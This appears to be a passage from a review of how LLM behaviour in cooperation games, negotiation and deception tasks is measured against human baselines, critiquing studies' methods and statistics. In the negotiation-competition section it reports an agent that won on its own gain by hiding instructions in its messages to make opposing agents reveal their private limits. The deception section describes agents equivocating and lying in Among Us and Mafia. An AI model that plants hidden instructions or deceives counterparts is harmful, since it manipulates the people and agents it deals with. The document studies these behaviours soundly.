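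To compare payoffs across studies, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale them so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. This leaves two numbers to describe the game, the extra gain $g$ from defecting against a cooperator and the loss $\ell$ from cooperating with a defector. Both are 1 in the ten-round example above.

Suppose the partner cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the game. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, the game lasts $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average, so a player who keeps cooperating earns that many points. A player who defects at once earns $1+g$ and nothing afterwards. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if

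$$\delta \geq \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

Because the partner might also be someone who always defects, there is a stricter test. If both kinds of partner are equally likely, cooperating pays only when

$$\delta \geq \frac{g+\ell}{1+g+\ell}.$$

For the payoffs in the ten-round example, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. In people's seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 14% in experiments that failed the first test and 49% in those that passed it. For the stricter test, the averages were 16% and 56%. Passing either test doesn't guarantee cooperation, and rates were high only where the conditions were very favourable.

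The loss $\ell$ strongly affects cooperation in practice. In two experiments with an 87.5% chance of another round, people in their seventh game cooperated 86% of the time when $\ell$ was 1/3 and only about a third of the time when it was 3.5. The gain $g$ was also slightly higher in the second experiment, but such a small difference would not explain the gap. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) varied the payoff for cooperating with a defector and found that cooperation changed whether or not players could communicate.

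Luck also affects how much people cooperate. People were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and they cooperated more after a game that happened to last long.

The payoffs also change how people respond to defection. In one experiment with $g$ and $\ell$ both equal to 1 and a 75% chance of another round, an estimated 40% of people played tit-for-tat, 21% never cooperated again after a defection, 30% always defected, and none always cooperated. When $g$ and $\ell$ were both 2, the share who always defected rose to 64%. These estimates assume that each person follows one strategy from a fixed list, with occasional mistakes. Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer this method to looking only at a player's reaction to the previous round, which misses strategies that depend on earlier rounds.

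Players' experience is the condition researchers are most likely to overlook when they take a human cooperation rate from an earlier study. An LLM that starts every game with no record of earlier games lacks the practice that people have by their fifteenth game. Researchers should either compare it with people's first game or give it a record of fourteen earlier games with other partners.

### The Barcelona games and three small models

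Varying the payoffs, as the Barcelona experiment did, avoids depending on a single set of them. The festival visitors played one-shot games and earned lottery tickets for their points. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points and mutual defection 5. The payoff for cooperating with a defector, $S$, ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $T$, from 5 to 15, which gives 121 combinations.

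Most of these games belong to one of four types. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the grid includes the harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does, and the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of what the partner does.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave the same games to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model played every game 20 times. For each game, the researchers compared the models' cooperation rates with people's and with the Nash equilibrium.

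| Player | Average cooperation | Mean squared gap from people | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | — | — | 0.78 |
| Llama | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.722 | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 0.568 | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.78 | — |

The equilibrium has the largest squared gap from people's choices, even though its average is the closest to theirs. Llama predicts people's choices better, but its typical error is still about 18 percentage points per game (the square root of 0.031). Some of that error is chance, because 20 runs give a rough estimate of a model's rate in any one game.

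Llama and people both cooperate most when $S$ is at least as large as $T$, so that a cooperator never ends up with less than the partner. Cooperation is just as clearly the best choice in other harmony games, but people cooperate less in them. The original researchers explained this by sorting people into types. The largest type, at 30%, cooperated only when they could not end up with less than their partner.

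### How much of the match came from the method

Llama showed this pattern only after several rounds of refinement. Cera Palatsi and colleagues began with the original human instructions, but the models produced chatty answers and reasoned poorly about the payoffs. The researchers shortened the text, replaced the lottery tickets with 10 euros a point, and stressed that each prize depended only on a player's own points. They then tried four ways of getting an answer:

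1. When they asked Llama for its choice alone, it cooperated almost at random.
2. When they let it write a long answer and had Qwen pick out the choice, it began to cooperate more in harmony games.
3. When they also told it to group the outcomes by its own choice and compare them step by step, the human pattern started to appear.
4. When they also had Qwen reject answers with faulty logic and made Llama play those games again, its choices came to resemble people's closely.

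The researchers kept the step-by-step prompt that made Llama and Mistral cooperate most in games where $S$ is at least as large as $T$, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice in those games. They chose the prompt for Qwen's logic check in the same way. They didn't choose prompts for their fit to human data, which would have made the comparison with people circular.

Those are also the games in which people cooperate most, so this rule pushed the models towards the human pattern. It directly affected only 21 of the 121 games, and it cannot by itself explain why Llama cooperated less in the others. But the instructions for the logic check included three examples of good reasoning, two leading to cooperation in games where $S$ exceeded $T$ and one leading to defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Llama ended up with roughly this pattern. The researchers also knew the human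 results throughout, which could have led them to stop refining when the results looked right.

The refined task also differed from the one people had done. Nobody rejected people's choices for faulty reasoning, and the prompt told models that differences in points didn't matter, while almost a third of the human players behaved as if they did.

Several features of the study guard against circularity. The researchers gave the models no personas, used neutral labels for the choices and assigned the labels at random. They also put all three models through the same procedure. Mistral helped select the prompts, as Llama did, but its behaviour still did not resemble people's, so the procedure alone does not produce a match with human behaviour.

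The strongest safeguard is a set of predictions for 320 new games, with $S$ and $T$ each ranging from 0 to 20. The researchers preregistered a human experiment to test them, publishing its design before anyone had collected the data. Llama's pattern and the equilibrium differ for some of these games. When $S$ and $T$ are both 20, for instance, Llama's pattern implies high cooperation, while the equilibrium rate is 60%. The paper reports no human results for the new games, so it shows that Llama can be made to fit known data but not whether it can predict new data.

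A held-out test would show how much the refinement contributed to the model's fit. Researchers would choose the prompt, the logic check and every other setting using some of the games, then measure how far the fit drops when the model is scored on people's choices in the rest. New games would be better than held-back old ones, because models may have memorised the Barcelona results.

The test should also include a cheaper rival than an LLM. The original researchers' types give one:

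| Type of person | Share | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | $S$ is at least $T$ |
| Pessimist | 21% | $S$ is above 5 |
| Optimist | 20% | $T$ is below 10 |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random |

If the last group cooperates half the time, these shares imply cooperation rates of 94% when $S$ is at least $T$, 64% in other harmony games, about 44% in stag hunts and snowdrift games, and 23% in prisoner's dilemmas. An LLM adds little as a model of people if it can't predict behaviour in new games better than this simple calculation.

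### Newer models

Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma varied widely among the 25 newer models that Affonso tested, and depended heavily on who had made the model. Anthropic's four most capable models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. It rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A comparison with human data that holds for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

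Ratios can make such changes look larger than they are. The defection rate rises from 49.7% for GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% for GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double, but Affonso warns that someone who makes this upgrade will get a model that defects 33 times more often. The factor of 33 describes the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and Gemini 3 Pro in 87%, so measuring only first-round cooperation would have hidden the gap between them in the last round. Affonso gives an example in which Claude cooperates again after its partner has defected twice in a row. A single example is weak evidence, but few people in the repeated games described above would have done the same.

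These rates also average over very different opponents, because the models played one another as well as fixed programs, such as one that always defects. The published human averages come from people playing people, so the study's ranking of the models is much more reliable than its comparison of them with a human baseline.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, uses a closer human baseline but older and smaller models. It compares five open models with people who played 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or a new partner each round. Each model was prompted to play as a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy.

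| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated about half as often when partners changed. Phi cooperated more often when partners changed, and the other two models, Falcon 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did not show the human drop either. Phi's cooperation rate with a fixed partner, 28.0%, almost exactly matched the human rate with changing partners, so a researcher who compared the averages without checking the conditions could have called Phi human-like.

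The condition with changing partners was not well matched, because each model played an agent without memory instead of a series of different partners. Each result also comes from a single run of 100 rounds, which makes the figure for Phi especially uncertain because its play varied a lot. Qwen's constant cooperation is much harder to attribute to chance.

All five models earned more than people did when partners changed, again because of whom they played. Qwen scored 300 points because it and its partner both cooperated every time.

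### Scores without a human baseline

Models that reason before they answer seem to contribute less to public goods than other models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models were more likely to keep their money while benefiting from what others gave. People contribute an average of 37.7% of their money in standard public goods games, according to a figure cited by Affonso.

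*CoopEval* finds that frequent defection is no longer limited to reasoning models. It tested six model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in four one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting a partner with an investment, and a game in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. All the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated, though it contributed to the public good in only about 20% of cases.

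This result is weaker evidence of selfishness than it appears, because the researchers told every model to maximise its own points. Gemini 3 Flash, which hardly ever cooperated in this study, cooperated more than half the time in Affonso's ten-round games. The studies used different prompts and numbers of rounds, and either difference could explain the gap.

Tewolde and colleagues then added features that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players, and measured the models' average scaled payoff.

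| Added feature | Average scaled payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| A record of each new partner's past play | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can choose on players' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

A more detailed record, which also covered the past play of earlier partners, lowered the score to 0.23.

*CoopEval* tested only LLMs playing with one another, so its scores can show which features help these models cooperate and which models earn the most in those games, but not whether the models cooperate more or less than people. The payoffs in its prisoner's dilemma make a group's score equal to its cooperation rate. People who cooperated 37% of the time, the published average for one-shot games, would therefore score 0.37. But that average comes from games with different payoffs, and nobody told those people to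 maximise their points.

Some of the human data needed for a better comparison already exist. The repeated version of this prisoner's dilemma has $g$ and $\ell$ equal to 1 and an 80% chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection includes experiments with the same rescaled payoffs and a 75% or 90% chance of another round. A researcher could run the models at those two settings and compare their first-round choices with people's.

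Individual scores in *CoopEval* can be misleading as measures of cooperation. In the one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated most and had the lowest score, −0.13, because the other models exploited it. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts let players collect payments from one another.

Even a whole group's payoff can mislead when the task is hard, because a group that fails may be either unwilling or unable to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated these two explanations in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using information that other copies held. Sharing cost nothing, and the copies were told to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers automated either the requests for information, leaving the models to decide whether to share, or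 the sharing, leaving the models to ask for what they needed and submit their work.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

The percentages are shares of what a program with a perfect strategy achieved. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had fairly similar scores in normal play, but GPT-5-mini did the work well and often failed to share, while Gemini shared readily and did the work badly. The experiment does not perfectly separate the ability to do the work from the willingness to share. Automated requests should have made the task easier, but they reduced o3-mini's score by two-thirds, so the automation itself probably changed how that model behaved. A similar experiment with groups of ten people would show how often human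 colleagues ignore requests they could answer without losing anything.

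## Measuring negotiation

Unlike players in most of the games described so far, who chose from a few fixed options, negotiators set the terms themselves. They usually know only what a deal is worth to their own side, and they can walk away. Researchers therefore judge both the deals negotiators reach and how they reach them, mostly with five measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of negotiations that end in a deal |
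| Own gain | What a negotiator ends up with, minus what they would have had without a deal |
| Joint surplus share | Total gain of all parties, divided by the largest total they could have reached |
| Concession pattern | How far and how soon a negotiator's offers move towards the other side |
| Other side's satisfaction | The counterpart's rating of the deal and of how the negotiation went |

Researchers can calculate own gain and joint surplus only if they know what every possible deal is worth to each side. Most experiments therefore assign these values, for instance by telling players how much they will be paid for each item at the end.

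### A trade in red and green chips

Suppose a seller and a buyer each hold 10 red and 10 green chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to both. A red chip is worth $0.30 to the seller and $0.80 to the buyer. If the seller trades 4 red chips for 4 of the buyer's green ones, the seller gives up chips worth $1.20 and receives chips worth $2.00, a gain of $0.80. The buyer gives up chips worth $2.00 and receives chips worth $3.20, a gain of $1.20.

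Together they gain $2.00. Every red chip that moves to the buyer adds $0.50 to the total, so moving all ten would add $5.00. The swap achieves 40% of that.

The price doesn't affect the total, because green chips are worth the same to both players. It only determines how they split the gain. For all 10 red chips, the seller needs at least 6 green chips to avoid a loss. The buyer would gain at any price below 16 but has only 10 green chips.

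| Price of 10 red chips | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 green chips | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| 7 green chips | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| 8 green chips | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| 9 green chips | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| 10 green chips | $2.00 | $3.00 |

The buyer and the seller would both accept any price from 7 to 10, and at 6 the seller would neither gain nor lose. An equal split would take 11 green chips, more than the buyer has.

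Suppose three sellers each meet many such buyers. The cautious seller swaps 4 red chips for 4 green ones, and every buyer accepts. The tough seller asks for 10 green chips in exchange for all 10 red ones, and half the buyers refuse. The generous seller asks for only 7 green chips, and every buyer accepts. The table shows the averages per negotiation, calculated from this invented behaviour.

| Seller | Agreement rate | Own gain | Joint surplus share | Buyer's gain |
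|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | $0.80 | 40% | $1.20 |
| Tough | 50% | $1.00 | 50% | $1.50 |
| Generous | 100% | $0.50 | 100% | $4.50 |

The tough seller earns the most but reaches the fewest deals. The generous seller earns the least but produces twice as much joint surplus as the tough one. The cautious seller always reaches a deal but wastes more of the possible gain than any other seller. A firm choosing an agent to sell its goods would care most about the seller's own gain, while a marketplace operator might care more about joint surplus.

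Averaging over completed deals alone would change the result again, because it leaves out the buyers who walked away. The tough seller gains an average of $2.00 per completed deal, but $1.00 per negotiation.

Negotiations with the same outcome can have different concession patterns. If the seller opens at 10 green chips, the buyer opens at 6 and they settle on 9, the seller has moved by one chip and the buyer by three. A seller who opened at 9 and never moved would get the same price, but the buyer might find that seller much harder to deal with.

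### How 216 people compared with AI agents

The chip example simplifies a game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In the original, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players take turns, nine in all, offering chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two decide simultaneously whether to accept, and if both do, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade. Players can see past trades and everyone's chips, but they cannot see each other's values or exchange messages.

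The researchers recruited 216 people online and put them in groups of three. Twenty-four groups played with two colours, 24 with three and 24 with four. Each group played two games, for a total of 144. Participants received $4 plus a bonus that depended on their trades, and their average pay was $12.24.

Qian and colleagues then replayed every game with AI agents, using the same starting chips and private values. Each group consisted of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, or Bayesian agents, which are programs written specifically for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the values the other players might have. It makes the offer with the highest expected gain, given how likely someone is to accept. It also learns from each answer. For example, if a player with enough red chips refuses to give 3 of them for 3 green ones, the agent infers that red is worth at least $0.50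 to that player.

To score the groups, the researchers calculated the largest total gain available in each game. If $a_{ig}$ is the number of chips of colour $g$ that player $i$ holds at the end, and $v_{ig}$ is what each is worth to that player, the best allocation solves

$$\max_{a}\,\sum_i \sum_g v_{ig}\,a_{ig}.$$

The total number of chips of each colour must stay the same, no player can hold a negative number, and every player must end with at least as much value as they started with. The result is called a Pareto bound because of the last condition, since a Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and harms no one. In the two-player example, this condition rules out any price below 6 green chips, and the bound is a gain of $5.00.

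We should not expect groups to reach this bound, and a score of 60% can reflect good play. The calculation uses everyone's private values and leaves out the limit of nine offers. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed in 1983 that when values are private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient outcome while giving everyone a reason to be truthful.

### Why equal totals hid different conduct

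In games with two, three and four colours, people reached 60%, 59% and 54% of the bound, and GPT-4o reached 69%, 62% and 54%. The differences between people and GPT-4o were not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that they were equally good. In the games with three and four colours, people did significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and significantly worse than the Bayesian agents.

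The table shows the three-colour game. The last two columns cover accepted offers only.

| Players | Share of the bound | Chips given per chip received (median) | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.0 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.6 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.5 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.9 | $3.17 |

People's offers were mostly close to one chip for one chip. GPT-4o usually gave more chips than it received, kept little of the gain and had few offers rejected. Yet its groups did about as well as groups of people.

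In the two-player example, a seller who swaps 8 red chips for 8 green ones gains $1.60, and the buyer gains $2.40. If the seller takes only 5 green chips for the same 8 red ones, the seller gains $0.10 and the buyer gains $3.90. The total is $4.00 in both cases, or 80% of the maximum, so a researcher who measured only joint surplus would miss the difference in how the gains are split.

GPT-4o loses little by being generous when its partners are equally generous copies of itself. If it played with people, who kept more for themselves when they made proposals, it would probably earn less than they did. The study didn't test this because it had no groups that mixed people and GPT-4o.

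Qian and colleagues interpret people's one-for-one offers as reflecting a fairness norm, and many participants mentioned fairness in a survey after the game. But trading equal numbers of chips does not necessarily produce equal gains, and players could not see what others gained. One-for-one offers may also have been popular because the rule was easy to follow.

The reason for GPT-4o's generosity is also unclear. The researchers suggest that its training rewarded agreeable answers or made it avoid risk, but poor arithmetic could produce similar offers. Human participants could see what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade. The published prompts gave the models the change in value when they answered an offer, but not when they made one. Gemini lost an average of $0.31 on its accepted offers in the two-colour game, which looks more like a mistake than a concession because the prompt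 told it never to propose a trade at a loss.

The exchange ratio doesn't fully describe how a player negotiates either. Accepted offers from the Bayesian agents had nearly the same ratio as people's but gained the proposer more than twice as much, so those agents must have made larger trades or chosen better colours. Qian and colleagues also tested two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and about 90% of the models' offers exchanged one chip for one other. Those offers would look human by ratio alone, but they produce very little surplus. In the two-player example, a single one-for-one swap achieves 10% of the maximum.

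The researchers also looked for regret, or cases where a player could have done better by choosing differently. In one game, a player accepted an early trade and then lacked the chips for a better one on the next turn. They call this forced regret, and LLMs had slightly more of it than people did. Forced regret may indicate poor planning, but nobody could have known which offers would come later.

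Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about several LLMs in the version they presented at a conference that March. They specified that people and LLMs achieved comparable totals within their own groups, and that the LLMs' offers were usually acceptable to other LLMs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to current models, but evaluations of any model need to check offers as well as totals.

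### People negotiating with an AI agent

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) contains a much larger set of human data. Each participant played directly against an AI agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in one of three types of game. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which may lose value with each round. In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer take turns proposing a price. In the persuasion game, a seller describes products whose quality the buyer cannot see. Many versions of these games let players write free text.

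The study reports 3,405 human participants from MTurk. The number of different people may be lower, because that figure closely matches the number of games and workers could return after 12 hours. Total pay was $2,245, or about 66 cents a game.

Thirteen LLMs played the same types of game with one another. The table shows each player's own gain relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash's, statistically adjusted for opponents and game settings.

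| Game and role | People | Range across the 13 LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, proposes first | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Bargaining, proposes second | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Negotiation, seller | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| Negotiation, buyer | −14.5 | 0 to +5.3 |
| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | 0 to +28.3 |

People came first or last in every role, so an average over all six would be a poor measure of how well they negotiate. In the bargaining game, for example, they did better than every LLM when they made the first offer and worse than every LLM when they received it.

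Shapira and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the first offer, letting it influence what they consider reasonable. The correlation between the opener's first offer and final payoff was 0.63 when an LLM opened against a person, but only 0.18 when a person opened against an LLM. But people would produce the same pattern if they accepted first offers more often than LLMs do, because an accepted first offer determines the payoff. Comparing the counteroffers of people who rejected the first offer would help separate these explanations.

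The comparison between people and LLMs also has a weakness, because people played only Gemini 1.5 Flash while the LLMs played all 13 models. The adjustment assumes that a given opponent is equally hard for everyone, but the study's results contradict this. Mistral Large was the most successful first proposer against Claude 3.5 Sonnet but ranked eleventh of 13 in that role overall. A fairer test would compare people's results with those of LLMs in the same game settings against Gemini 1.5 Flash alone.

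The human sample is also selective. Of the 4,652 players who started, 26.8% failed an attention check, and Shapira and colleagues removed their games. Most of these players failed at the end, when they answered a question about the rules incorrectly. The human baseline therefore includes only people who understood the game. Chatbots may also have written some of the "human" messages, since Xu and Malkin later found a lot of suspected AI use on MTurk.

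The study also measures fairness, in a way that can reward failure. If the first player gets a share $p$ of the money, the fairness score in the bargaining game is

$$1 - 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

An equal split gets a fairness score of 1, and a 90–10 split gets 0.36. No deal also scores 1, because both players get nothing. A negotiator who rejects every offer therefore gets a perfect score, so the score is hard to interpret without the agreement rate.

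*LLM Rationalis?* compares the concessions of human negotiators with those of four LLMs, in free text and in purely numerical offers. It fits an S-shaped curve to each series of offers and measures when the negotiator concedes and how rigid they are. People adapted smoothly to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The LLMs tended to start at one extreme of the range of possible deals and stay near fixed points, even when their bargaining power changed.

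This result may still be compatible with the finding that GPT-4o makes generous offers, because an offer that leaves the proposer almost nothing is also at an extreme of the possible range. An agent can therefore be both generous and rigid, which is another reason to report concessions separately from gains.

None of these results supports a claim that AI agents negotiate as well as professionals. Both Qian et al. and Shapira et al. recruited online workers, who may have little bargaining experience and had only small sums at stake.

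### A competition between AI agents

Some prominent studies of AI negotiation have no human comparison group. For example, in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), people from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. The final version, published in PNAS in June 2026, covers more than 180,000, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026).

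Every agent in the preprint ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results come from the instructions and from chance. The agents negotiated the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on those they cared less about. The researchers measured each agent's own gain, the joint surplus, the number of turns needed and the other side's satisfaction, which the opposing agent rated using an established questionnaire.

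An agent's rank can differ greatly between these measures. One agent ranked first for own gain by hiding instructions in its messages that got other agents to reveal their private limits, but its opponents' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner, which prepared systematically before each negotiation, did well on every measure. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint surplus, the 97th for satisfaction and the 93rd for own gain.

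Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, they earned less per completed deal but more overall when failed negotiations were included. This resembles the difference between the generous and tough sellers, except in overall earnings. Another agent, told to be ruthless and ignore fairness, earned little because so many opponents walked away.

The competition can show which instructions work best with this model against these opponents, but not whether the agents negotiate better than people. It also cannot establish that warmth caused the better results, because participants chose how warm to make their instructions, and the warm ones may also have been better in other ways. Giving agents the same instructions with and without warm language would test this directly.

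A side study provides more information about people. By the time of the preprint, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.54 with those from AI agents. An AI agent's rating is therefore a rough guide to how people would feel, with about 70% of the variation in people's ratings left unexplained. The human data were still incomplete, because the researchers wanted at least 100 negotiations per agent before ranking the agents. A human baseline would also require pairs of people to negotiate the same cases.

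### Agents trading for Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company ran in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what price. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised and haggled in free text on Slack, with no human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

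Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel, but only one run determined the real exchange. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Random assignment makes the comparison between the models fairly convincing.

Employees represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. These price estimates are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have found better trading partners.

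Satisfaction barely reflected this advantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees' ratings of their deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but the results are a good reason to measure gains directly rather than rely on satisfaction.

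Price isn't enough to judge a deal either. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, so even at a good price, the deal could be worth very little to him.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices. Instructions mattered a great deal in the competition, but competitors spent days refining complete strategies for one model, while the employees stated their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes.

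*Project Deal* shows that agents can complete trades their owners broadly accept and that the choice of model affects the price, but not whether the employees would have done better by haggling themselves. Another run with the same goods and budgets, but with people writing their own messages, would have provided a human baseline. In the interviews, sellers had already given their lowest prices and buyers had said what they were willing to pay, so Anthropic could also have estimated how much of the possible surplus each market achieved.

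## Measuring deception

Deceiving someone means deliberately leading them to believe something false. A seller who falsely claims to have another buyer waiting may get a better price, and none of the measures of negotiation would record the lie. Deception is harder to count than cooperation or agreements because a vague answer or a carefully chosen truth can deceive someone, not just a lie.

### Lies the rules require and lies players choose

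In a social deduction game such as Mafia or Werewolf, a few players with secret roles work against the rest and try to avoid discovery. These roles require deception, so the players' lies don't show how honest they would be elsewhere. The game can test skill, or how well a player deceives when the rules call for it. To measure the propensity to deceive, researchers need a situation in which a player can gain by lying but is free to tell the truth.

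### Four measures

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | How often a player says something it knows to be untrue | Misses vague or selective statements that mislead |
| Beliefs changed | What listeners believe or plan before and after a message | Also counts honest persuasion |
| Detection by judges | How often someone who reads the transcript picks out the deceiver | Depends on the judge and on how honest players talk |
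| Wins in mixed play | How often an agent beats people in a game that rewards deception | Depends on other skills, such as tactics |

Counting false statements works only when both researchers and the player know the truth. A computer version of the game Among Us meets the first condition, because it logs every move. Impostors secretly kill crew members and then deny it in meetings. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 such games between agents based on the model Llama 3.2. The impostors rarely told outright lies, so a simple count of lies would have made them look almost honest. They mostly equivocated, making statements too vague to be proven false. They equivocated more under social pressure, though it rarely helped them win.

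Players can also deceive without speaking. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft and identified 23 kinds of deception. Eleven of these involve no words, such as pretending to do a crew member's task. Blending in with the crew in this way distinguished winning models from losing ones better than anything they said. Changing an agent's memory, planning or prompt also changed its win rate, even with the same underlying model, so a score in these games reflects the whole agent rather than the model alone.

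A judge's accuracy on lies means little without its accuracy on truths. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes an experiment in which AI judges were right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of true statements, because they called most statements lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths, they would be right 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Asking the judge to name a fixed number of suspects avoids this problem, because it can't raise its score by suspecting everyone.

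### Mafia games by people and by GPT-4o

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used that kind of judge to compare 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. The human games come from a collection published in July 2022 by Ibraheem and colleagues, who recruited 460 Americans on MTurk. The collection predates ChatGPT, so chatbot-written messages are not a concern.

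Each AI game had two mafia members and eight bystanders. During the day, all the players chatted for two and a half minutes and then voted to eliminate someone. At night, the mafia members talked privately and chose a bystander to kill. The bystanders won by voting out both mafia members, and the mafia won once they made up half of the remaining players. Each agent repeatedly decided whether to send a message or wait, which is closer to how people chat than speaking in turn, as many earlier AI versions required.

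GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, read the public part of each game, without the roles of eliminated players, and named two suspects. The researchers gave it the transcript up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on. The table shows how often it named at least one mafia member, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
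|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All | 58 of 111 (52.27%) | 51 of 87 (58.62%) |

The judge named both mafia members in 8.09% of the AI transcripts and 12.64% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that LLMs blend in better than people and so deceive more effectively.

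### Why these games don't show that LLMs deceive better

The difference is small enough to be chance. Across both groups the judge succeeded in 55% of transcripts, so the difference in standard errors is

$$\frac{0.586 - 0.523}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 \times \left(\frac{1}{111} + \frac{1}{87}\right)}} \approx 0.9.$$

If the judge were equally good at both kinds of transcript, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the 198 transcripts as independent when they are overlapping portions of 63 games. On day two, the last day for which every game contributes a transcript, the gap is less than half a standard error.

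Part of the gap also comes from the number of players. The human games averaged 9.46 players and the AI games had 10, so a random guess is more likely to pick a mafia member in a human game. Kao and colleagues put the chance level at 40.29% for the human games and 37.77% for the AI games. The judge beat chance by 18.3 percentage points in the human games and 14.5 in the AI games. Adjusting for chance therefore reduces the gap from 6.4 points to 3.8.

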